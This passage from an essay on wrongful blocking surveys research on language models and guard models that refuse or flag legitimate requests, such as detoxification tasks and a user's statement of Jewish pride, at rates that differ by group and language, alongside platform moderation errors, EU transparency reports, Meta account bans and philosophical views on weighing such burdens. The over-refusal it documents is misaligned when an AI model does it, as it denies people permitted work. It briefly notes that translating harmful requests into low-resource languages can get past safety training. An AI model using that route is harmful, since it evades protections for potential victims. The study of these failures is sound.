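A user can also trigger a refusal by writing about a group. Detoxification, the legitimate task of rewriting hate speech in neutral language, almost always involves doing so. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 hateful or offensive English texts from three datasets. The models included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Since the instruction was harmless, the researchers counted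 every refusal as an error. They also counted answers that did the task but added moral advice, so their figures overstate how often users got no rewritten text.

Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across models and datasets. They were highest on the dataset with the most frequent mentions of social groups. Only about 20% of the refused texts in that dataset contained swear words, so swearing was not the main trigger.

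For each kind of target, Im and colleagues divided its share of the refused texts by its share of all texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, against 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of texts overall, these ratios would mean it refused about 16% of texts that attack a nationality and 8% of those that attack people for their sex or gender. A moderator who handles abuse of immigrants would then meet refusals about twice as often as one who handles sexist abuse. But the models were also more likely to refuse more toxic texts, and the ratios do not adjust for that, so the difference may arise because the texts about nationality were more toxic.

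In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in English on four sets of prompts and collected over seven million responses. One set contains about 125,000 harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of these statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory, which blocked a member of the group that the safety training was meant to protect.

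The statements are machine-generated, and some may be less harmless than their labels suggest. Many are remarks rather than requests, so a refusal burdens the user less than it would for a real question. Refusal rates on these statements varied widely among Meta's models. Llama-3.3-70B refused 2.0% and Llama-3-8B refused 17.1%, while the older Llama-2-7B refused 6.6%.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation across the 21 models between how often a model wrongly refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On a set of borderline requests, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless ones but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. A high rate of wrongful refusals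 therefore does not indicate that a model protects people well. The researchers conclude that models generally protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures clearly support this only for Airavata. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for instance, complied less often with hostile prompts about mental disability than with those about any other group.

Guard models also flag mentions of some groups more often than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran three guard models on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They identified which sentences mentioned people of a given gender or region, partly by looking up named people in the database Wikidata. The table shows the share of these sentences that each guard model flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

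| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guard models flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people. But two of the three flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men. Qwen3Guard's figures are high partly because the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as flags.

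These flag rates cannot be read as false-positive rates, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one of four filters that developers use to clean training data. The guard models flagged only about 1.5% to 4% of the sentences on the same pages that had triggered none of the filters. The sentences about different groups also differed in content. One filter, a list of sexual words, matched 99.3% of the sentences about Central America but 46.4% of those about Western Europe, so the guard models were probably reacting mostly to sexual content and would not necessarily block a question about Honduras. The same list matched 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, which may explain part of the gap between their flag rates. But such lists also catch harmless writing by sex educators and gay and transgender people, so a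 match doesn't prove that a sentence was pornographic.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged. That figure is weaker evidence of wrongful blocks than it seems, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students to decide whether to remove each sentence from a collection of documents by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. One student would have kept an advertisement for call girls so that sex workers would remain visible, but a guard model that flags it may be applying its policy correctly.

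The choice of guard model affects who is blocked, because each model enforces a different policy. Among the sentences that no filter had caught, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity or how the text represented people. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other but only about 0.3 with Llama Guard. Switching guard models can therefore change which users bear the burden, even if the total number of flags stays the same.

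None of these three studies keeps the wording fixed and changes only the group. When Wang and Song did that for hate-speech classification, most of the differences in wrongful flags between groups shrank or disappeared. Large differences in refusal between groups are well documented, but it is less certain how much of them comes from the group's name and how much from what people tend to write about the group.

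### Refusals in other languages

Im and colleagues repeated their detoxification test in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. In most of these languages, the models refused less often than in English. Texts about political ideology were still the most over-represented among the refusals in every language except German. The texts came from different datasets, so milder content could explain the lower rates. The researchers then had English texts translated into Chinese, detoxified in Chinese, and translated back, which cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%. Since the texts were the same, the language must have caused much of the drop.

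A low refusal rate in Chinese helps moderators who need toxic text rewritten, but it may also mean that the models' safety training works less well in Chinese. If so, harmful requests would also get through more easily. The detoxification test cannot show this because all its requests are legitimate.

Kim and colleagues tested harmful prompts in other languages, but only with OpenAI's Moderation API. It caught 31.9% of them in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Its false-positive rate stayed below 0.5% in all four, so speakers of the regional varieties got less protection without being wrongly blocked more often.

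In some languages, safety measures both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data could get them past chat models' safety training. The CSRT benchmark showed that some filters also block most harmless Bengali queries. These results come from different systems, so they do not show how often one product fails in both ways.

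An overall refusal rate can hide differences between groups, as the service-wide rate did for groups A and B. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But a model could wrongly refuse 10% of Bengali prompts and 0.2% of all others and still have an overall rate of about 0.4%, if 2% of the test prompts were in Bengali.

Figures for each language would reveal that gap, but they depend on the test prompts. Questions translated from English miss dialect and mixed language. They also leave out requests that arise only locally, such as a question about a regional medicine or about a political movement whose name a guard model associates with violence.

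## Content moderation and account bans on platforms

Researchers have studied wrongful blocks on social networks for longer than in AI assistants. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two 2019 papers that underlie much of the work on dialect. Sap and colleagues found that in widely used hate-speech datasets, posts with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled "toxic". Models trained on those datasets learned the same bias and were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias in the same direction in all five.

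### How classifiers learned to distrust a dialect

The error began with the annotators, the people who labelled the training data. They saw only the text of each tweet, not who had written it or to whom. Friends can greet each other with a word that would be an insult between strangers, and an annotator who doesn't speak the dialect will often assume it is an insult. A classifier trained on thousands of such labels treats the dialect itself as a warning sign.

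Sap and colleagues tested this explanation by telling annotators the likely dialect of each tweet, which made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, warns that knowing the dialect can reinforce annotators' prejudices.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The annotators' own race made no difference to how they rated posts in the dialect, so recruiting annotators by race alone might not remove the bias against it.

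Other researchers tried to correct the classifier instead. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which one part of a model is trained to detect toxic text while another part is trained to predict from the same internal data whether the text is in African American English. The model is also trained to make the dialect hard to predict. The paper reports far fewer false positives on African American English and almost no loss in detecting hate speech.

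This method is inherently limited because some words are hostile in one variety of English and friendly in another, and a classifier that can't tell the varieties apart has to treat both uses alike. The original problem has also persisted since the classifiers of 2019. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues found a small image-prompt filter that flagged harmless African American English twice as often as standard English.

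### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are particularly hard to classify because people can use the same word to attack a group or to express solidarity within it. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested four systems on HateCheck, a test set they had created, and found that the systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of its non-hateful statements with reclaimed slurs. Two commercial moderation services did worst. All four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many friendly examples of swearing and few of reclaimed slurs. In another 2021 study, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists because it classified the drag queens' playful insults as hostile.

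Platforms are now replacing such scorers with language models, which can read a moderation policy written in ordinary sentences. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether the change helps. Their November audit covers 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, used against Black people; the f-word, used against gay men; and the b-word, used against women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to the community. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the uses as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

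The audit compared four moderation tools (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard) with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat). The baseline was Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that is going out of service.

No system agreed reliably with the community members. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the scores for all three slurs together ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the f-word, it was slightly above or below chance, depending on the model family. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3.1, scored 0.04. Purpose-built moderation tools did no better as a group than general models.

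WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. It classified 37% of the posts correctly, while a screen that flagged every post would have been right about 41% of the time. A screen that treated every slur as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, after the researchers had given them extra instructions.

Part of the disagreement arose because the community members assumed that each author belonged to the group, while the standard instructions to the models didn't include this assumption. Like the 2019 annotators, the models had to judge a word without knowing the speaker. Platforms often don't know the speaker either, and some people who use these words are outsiders attacking the group.

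Chance and Chang then gave the general models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume that the author was a member of the community. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma received one added statement, that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. However, the statement also lowered its suspicion scores for derogatory posts, so the effect was close to that of a higher cut-off. For the n-word, the average score fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones.

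The systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black people, which is consistent with the earlier research, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With only 100 posts per slur, a few dozen judgments can change the ranking. The mix of sources also differed between slurs. About two-thirds of the b-word posts came from DynaHate, a collection written to challenge classifiers, compared with about a third of the f-word posts. Omni-Moderation's results are especially hard to interpret because the paper describes it as producing probability scores but also reports written labels and reasons from it.

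### Enforcement in different languages

A platform can wrongly remove posts in one language while leaving up abuse in another. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, to review its handling of posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy's 2022 report concluded that Meta had over-enforced its rules in Arabic and under-enforced them in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier, which should help it find abuse in Hebrew but does not by itself help Arabic speakers whose legitimate posts Meta removed.

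Sabadin and colleagues measured false positives and false negatives in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. Native speakers wrote or checked the test cases. Each language had several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies quoting an insult to challenge it, and about 140 hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The study tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages. Each table cell gives the share of harmless statements flagged, followed by the share of hateful ones missed.

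| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% / 42.1% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 51.8% / 40.0% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 61.8% / 18.6% | 23.0% / 24.3% | 61.2% / 5.7% |
| Arabic | 43.9% / 51.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7% / 18.6% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged Hindi statements less often than those in any other language. But it also missed 77% of the hateful Hindi statements, so its low false-positive rate came from poor comprehension of the text. The word list flagged no Hindi statements, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi words were in a different script from the statements.

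PolyGuard wrongly flagged harmless text in Arabic more often than in any other language. It also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

Changing the cut-off would not solve this, because the scores of hateful and harmless statements overlap too much in Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each system gives a random hateful statement a higher score than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. The larger Qwen3Guard did so 84% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. The figures for the smaller Qwen3Guard were 73%, 55% and 54%, so the larger model was considerably better in English but hardly any better in Arabic and Hindi, the two weakest languages.

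These error rates are much higher than a platform should expect on ordinary posts, because the harmless statements were designed to resemble harmful ones. The guard models were also built for AI assistants, not for social networks. Only the English set includes reclaimed slurs, which makes the English false-positive rates look worse by comparison. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds safety-detection systems, and the paper argues for an approach such a company might sell. The test material is public, however, so others can repeat the comparison.

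The Hindi result matters for South Asia, where many people write their languages in Latin letters or mix them with English. Similarly, Moroccans and Algerians often write their spoken Arabic in Latin letters and mix it with French, so a single figure for Arabic is weak evidence about how a system treats them.

For languages further south, Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, the collection in 15 African languages described earlier. AfriHate reports that classifier performance varied greatly by language. It also cites documented cases in the Global South where platforms failed to moderate at all, or removed legitimate posts because they contained a keyword. According to Amnesty International, Meta failed to respond adequately to posts attacking the Tigrayan community during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

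### What platforms report under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language. The first reports to use a common template cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight social networks.

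| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | All 24 EU languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | All 24 EU languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
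| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Only four of the eight platforms gave the figures by language that the law requires. Figures by country are a poor substitute because they combine people who speak different languages. Even figures for all 24 official EU languages would leave out Arabic, Hindi and all other languages, although millions of people in Europe speak them. The platforms completed a second round of reports in August 2026, according to Checkstep, which sells moderation software.

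Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the closest figure to a wrongful-block rate, though it does not give the false-positive rate on its own. On Facebook, 4% of automated removals were mistakes. If that rate applied to all 171.8 million actions that Facebook reported taking over six months on its own initiative under its terms, about 6.9 million of them would be mistakes.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, might seem to fill that gap, but the platforms evidently measured it on very different material. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful flag, so the three published figures together imply how common violations were in the set that the platform examined:

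share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The result is about 1% for YouTube, 75% for X and 96% for TikTok. If TikTok calculated all three figures from one set of posts, almost all of those posts broke the rules. For Snapchat the formula gives 145%, which is impossible, so its figures must come from different sets or from incompatible averages. A ranking of these platforms by accuracy would mostly reflect how each one chose its sample.

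TikTok may also use "recall" in an unusual sense. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision. If TikTok's recall is the share of known violations handled automatically, it leaves out violations that nobody found.

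The rules allow such differences. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the template defines which data a platform should use to calculate accuracy. A platform can have reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, or it can count every decision that no user successfully appealed as correct. Under the second method, a platform could improve its published accuracy by granting fewer appeals. Moderation would also appear very accurate for a language group whose members rarely appeal.

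Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a more limited use of appeals. Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of mistakes, though they cannot show the total. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be mistakes, removes a million posts, and restores 47,000 of them on appeal. If every restoration corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform missed its target unless more than 36% of the restorations were unjustified. It could run this check for each language to find problems, but passing would not show that a language is free of them. EU law doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance.

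Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions on appeal in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That total combines all platforms, so it cannot be used to test any one company's claims.

The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions, but it often contradicts the platforms' reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, while the database contains about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which decisions the published error rates cover.

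Even with better definitions, measured error rates can differ between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated 20 languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst results averaged 11 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and four points with 800. In a table of 24 languages, one can rank last by chance, so readers can't tell whether its speakers are really worse off unless the platform publishes its sample sizes.

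### A wave of mistaken account bans

From late 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users in the United States reported that Meta had suddenly closed their accounts and accused them of child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* describes a gym owner in Pennsylvania, an IT analyst in New Jersey and a teacher in Chicago. The teacher said Meta rejected his appeal within minutes and never explained what had triggered the ban. The analyst feared a visit from the police. Both men paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct customer support, and said it didn't help.

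Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’* reports similar cases in Massachusetts. A great-grandmother suspected that Meta had flagged a photograph of her with her first great-grandchild. A restaurant owner thought the cause was a video of her employees that she had captioned "love these kids". Meta did not confirm either explanation. If the users are right, the screen confused ordinary affection for children with abuse, much as a toxicity classifier confuses a friendly insult with a hostile one.

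The number of wrongful bans is unknown. A petition accusing Meta of wrongly disabling accounts had nearly 60,000 signatures when CBS News reported on it, but people can sign without having lost an account. Some complaints have other causes. A printer in Walpole, Massachusetts, thought Meta had suspended her accounts because of an attempted hack in 2024.

After months of questions from CBS News, a Meta spokesperson said the company would look into a list of affected accounts, but didn't answer questions about the accusations or the appeal process. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) cites a *Der Spiegel* report that Meta apologised in October 2026 for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, though apologising for one prominent account doesn't amount to admitting that a screening system was faulty.

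Complaints continued through 2026. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* investigation, mentions two blocked accounts: an English-teaching page with almost a million followers and JuneteenthNY, a project with more than 500,000. Meta did not identify the offending posts and rejected the appeals. In March, it had announced more powerful AI systems for moderation and said that people would keep the final say on appeals. But Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal only to more AI. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that in June the board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised "due process concerns" about account bans.

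Ströbele Romero writes that the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. The research on reclaimed slurs and drag queens' tweets makes it plausible that the bans affect queer users disproportionately. Opponents may also report these accounts more often, which could trigger more checks even if the classifier treated everyone alike.

News reports cannot show whether Meta wrongly bans some groups more often than others, because nobody outside Meta knows how many accounts of each kind it banned, how many of those bans were mistakes, or how many similar accounts it left alone. Suppose Meta wrongly banned 100,000 accounts at random and queer people ran 5% of all accounts. About 5,000 queer users would lose their accounts, enough for years of news stories, even though they were no more likely to be banned than anyone else. Conversely, a group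 wrongly banned at three times the normal rate could go unnoticed if its members had few followers and wrote in a language that few journalists read.

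## Deciding whose wrongful block counts for more

A false-positive rate counts a teacher who loses a Facebook account over a false accusation and an engineer whose chat drops to a weaker model as one error each. To compare the two, a defender has to estimate how much each error harmed the person, which is partly arithmetic, and decide whose harm should count for more, which philosophers disagree about.

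### What a block costs

Wrongful blocks differ widely in severity, length, alternatives and repetition.

| Wrongful block | What the person loses | How long it lasts | Alternatives | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | Some quality in the answer | Until the user switches back | The weaker model, or a competitor's | Likely in the same conversation, which still contains the request |
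| Rate limit on a shared address | Access to one website | Until the limit expires | Another connection, if there is one | Whenever the neighbours are busy |
| Failed identity check at OpenAI | A more capable model or an extra feature | Possibly for good, since staff cannot override the result | Whatever the user already had | At every attempt, if the software does not recognise the card |
| Mistaken ban from Instagram | Contacts, photographs, customers | Until an appeal succeeds, if it ever does | Other networks, without the same contacts | One ban is enough |

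The same block can harm one person much more than another. A ban that annoys a casual user can end a courier's or shopkeeper's income. Someone whose language only one assistant handles well has no good alternative. A ban for child exploitation is also an accusation, which harms the user even if the company restores the account the next day.

Groups with equal error rates can therefore bear unequal burdens, and when the rates differ, the gap in burdens can be larger than the gap in rates. Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical service's screen wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate users in group A and 1.5% in group B. Blocked members of A regain access in one day, while those in B wait ten days because few reviewers read their language. For every 1,000 legitimate users, A loses five days of access and B loses 150, which is thirty times as much even though B's error rate is only three times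 as high.

### One person, several checks

A user may have to get past a network check, an identity check and a guard model. Suppose these wrongly block 2%, 0.5% and 1% of legitimate users in group A, and the errors are independent. The share that meets at least one wrongful block is

1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.99) = 3.5%

If every rate is three times as high in group B, the share there is

1 − (0.94 × 0.985 × 0.97) = 10.2%

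The gap is much wider among people who meet more than one block.

| Wrongly blocked by | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one check | 3.5% | 10.2% | 2.9 times |
| At least two checks | 0.035% | 0.31% | 8.9 times |
| All three checks | 0.0001% | 0.0027% | 27 times |

In the hypothetical service, about 313 legitimate users in A and 309 in B would fail two or more checks, although A is nine times as large. Legitimate users in B would therefore be about nine times as likely to fail two or more checks, but a team that audits each check separately would find only a threefold gap.

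Errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling*, discuss an extreme case from policing. State troopers in New Jersey stopped Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist with a gold BMW, more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. He said he had never received a ticket. Stopping fifty drivers once each would have produced about the same number of stops, but no single driver would have carried so much of the burden.

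Errors by different companies can also fall on the same person. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examine this problem in hiring and lending. They argue that one employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason does not wrong the applicant merely by being arbitrary, because nobody owes it to others to pursue their own interests efficiently. But when many employers buy the same software, or competing products are trained on the same data, the same person is rejected everywhere and loses a large part of the opportunities open to others. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that serves each employer's aims may not justify it.

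Suppose the three checks belong to three competing AI companies, so that a user whom one rejects can try another. If their errors were independent, all three would turn away about one legitimate user in a million in group A and 27 in a million in group B. If the checks shared a flaw, so that everyone who failed the most lenient one also failed the other two, the figures would be 5,000 and 15,000 in a million. Each company's error rate would be the same in both cases, so none of them could detect the problem alone. The problem could also arise if groups A and B had equal error rates.

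AI screens share errors. Wang and Song found that four language models misjudged many of the same statements. Creel and Hellman say the concern matters less in less important areas of life. For most people, losing access to every AI assistant is less serious than losing every chance of a job, but the difference is smaller for those whose work depends on an assistant.

### Ways of weighing the burdens

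The simplest position is to count every wrongful block equally. Suppose the defender of the hypothetical service can make only one improvement: cutting group A's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, which spares about 899 people, or cutting group B's from 1.5% to 0.7%, which spares about 799. Under equal counting, the defender should choose the improvement for A, even though members of B would then be nearly four times as likely as members of A to be wrongly blocked.

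Equal counting doesn't require the defender to judge whose life is worse or ask users about their income or ethnicity. It also looks less harsh if the defender measures the burden of each block instead of just counting blocks. If a block lasts one day in group A and ten in group B, the work on A prevents 899 days of wrongful blocking and the work on B prevents 7,990, so B comes first without any special weight for its members.

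Two people may lose the same amount from a wrongful block but start from different positions. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, sparing a struggling street trader a day's lockout would count for more than sparing a well-paid lawyer the same loss. The extra weight depends on how badly off the trader is in absolute terms, and the gap between the two people has no importance in itself.

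A defender could close the gap between A and B by making the screen worse for A, for instance by demanding from A alone an extra identity check that catches no additional misuse. Anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in this change, even though it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and the priority view does not face it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, uses the objection against the idea that a rule is unjust simply because it disadvantages one group more than another. He also argues that justice concerns individuals, and that group averages ignore how harms and benefits are spread within a group.

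Under the priority view, which gives extra weight to the worse off, a prosperous member of group B may have a weaker claim than a poor member of group A. Services rarely know who is poor, so a defender who adopts this view will often have to use group membership as a rough stand-in. The defender also has to choose how much extra weight to give, because the view doesn't specify an amount.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to adding up burdens across people at all. On his account, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and people may object to a principle only because of what it does to individuals. He imagines a technician trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him however many people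 are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

Suppose two screens catch the same misuse. One interrupts 6,000 legitimate users for an hour each, while the other locks out 60 for 90 working hours each, a little over two weeks. The second screen blocks far fewer people and takes up less of their time in total, 5,400 hours compared with 6,000. The first is still preferable under Scanlon's approach, because someone who loses two weeks' work has a stronger complaint than anyone who loses an hour.

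It is harder to say whether to assess the complaint before or after the screen runs. Beforehand, each user faces only a small risk of a long lockout and might accept it. Afterwards, 60 people have suffered one. If only outcomes count, almost every screen gives somebody a strong complaint, but so does having no screen, because misuse has victims too. If only the risk beforehand counts, it hardly matters that it is certain some people will lose two weeks' work. Repeated blocks are an easier case, because someone who has failed the same check five times has good reason to expect a sixth failure and can object in advance.

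The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks who decides to take a risk, who is exposed to it and who gains from it. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. In misuse screening, the company sets the cut-off and legitimate users bear the errors. The benefits go to potential victims of misuse, many of whom have never used the service, and to the company, which avoids scandals and lawsuits. Members of group B are three times as likely to be wrongly blocked as members of group A, but nothing suggests that they get three times the protection. The company bears few of the errors it chooses to tolerate, which is a reason to distrust its estimate of what is acceptable.

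### Harm as a side effect

Defenders can say that they foresaw blocking honest users but did not intend it. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, sets conditions under which a person may cause a foreseen harm. The act must be permissible in itself. The person must intend the good and not the harm, and not use the harm as a means to the good. The good must also be proportionate to the harm. In the standard example, a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to break the enemy's morale.

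An ordinary wrongful block meets the doctrine's conditions about intention. Locking out an honest chemist does nothing to stop a poisoner, and the company would let the chemist through if it could tell the two apart. The doctrine does not excuse deliberate exclusions in the same way. A company that refuses to serve a country intends to keep its residents out, so it has to justify the rule on other grounds.

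The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought soldiers could satisfy the doctrine too easily, simply by not wanting the deaths they expected to cause. He required a second intention, that soldiers also try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so, for example by flying lower to bomb more accurately.

For the defender of a screen, the equivalent burden is spending money or staff time, or delaying a release. It might hire reviewers who read the language or pay native speakers to write training examples. Loosening the screen alone would not meet Walzer's demand, because the extra misuse would mainly harm its victims rather than the defender. Sometimes the defender's burden is small. When Kim and colleagues retrained an image-prompt filter, a few dozen dialect examples almost closed the gap, though covering the speech of real users would probably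 take more.

A disparity may still be an unintended side effect even if the defender has known about it for years, repeats it and could avoid it. But the doctrine also requires the harm to be proportionate to the benefit, and the defence is weaker on this point. The hypothetical screen wrongly blocks about 1,499 members of group B. About 500 of these blocks would remain even if the screen were as accurate for B as for A. If better training would catch the same misusers without the other 999, those blocks add nothing to security. A defender who knows this and declines to pay for the training has to show that the money it saves justifies the extra harm.

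The defender may answer that its budget is limited and that other repairs would help more people. That is a fair reply if the defender has compared the repairs, since Walzer gives no formula for how much it must sacrifice. The defender also has to judge whether the burden is proportionate over the whole time the screen is in use, because a delay that is trivial for one request may be disproportionate for someone who faces it every week.

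### The dispute over profiling

Philosophers have argued about police officers taking race into account when deciding whom to stop, a practice that deliberately burdens one group. Mogensen cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans said the police should never do this when stopping motorists, but doubts that philosophers have fully explained what makes it wrong.

Risse and Zeckhauser offer a qualified defence of racial profiling in their 2004 article. They assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that stopping them more often prevents more crime than other measures at the same cost. If either assumption is false, they say, the question of whether profiling is justified does not arise. They also condemn police abuse and stops beyond the number that helps the investigation.

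The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued that profiling does more harm than good because of the resentment, hurt and distrust it causes. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm is "expressive", meaning it comes mainly from other injustices that a stop brings to mind. They imagine ending profiling while leaving the rest of American racism in place, and conjecture that Black Americans would be only slightly better off. In their view, only this difference, the incremental harm, counts against profiling. They admit they have no conclusive evidence that it is small.

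Lever (2005), in *Why Racial Profiling is Hard to Justify*, disputed this defence. Lever (2007) corrected one misreading of that paper and restated the objections. Lever argues that profiling can add to racism as well as reflect it, because it encourages people to think of criminals as Black, probably discourages Black people from living in white neighbourhoods or joining the police, and leads officers to expect danger when they stop a Black driver.

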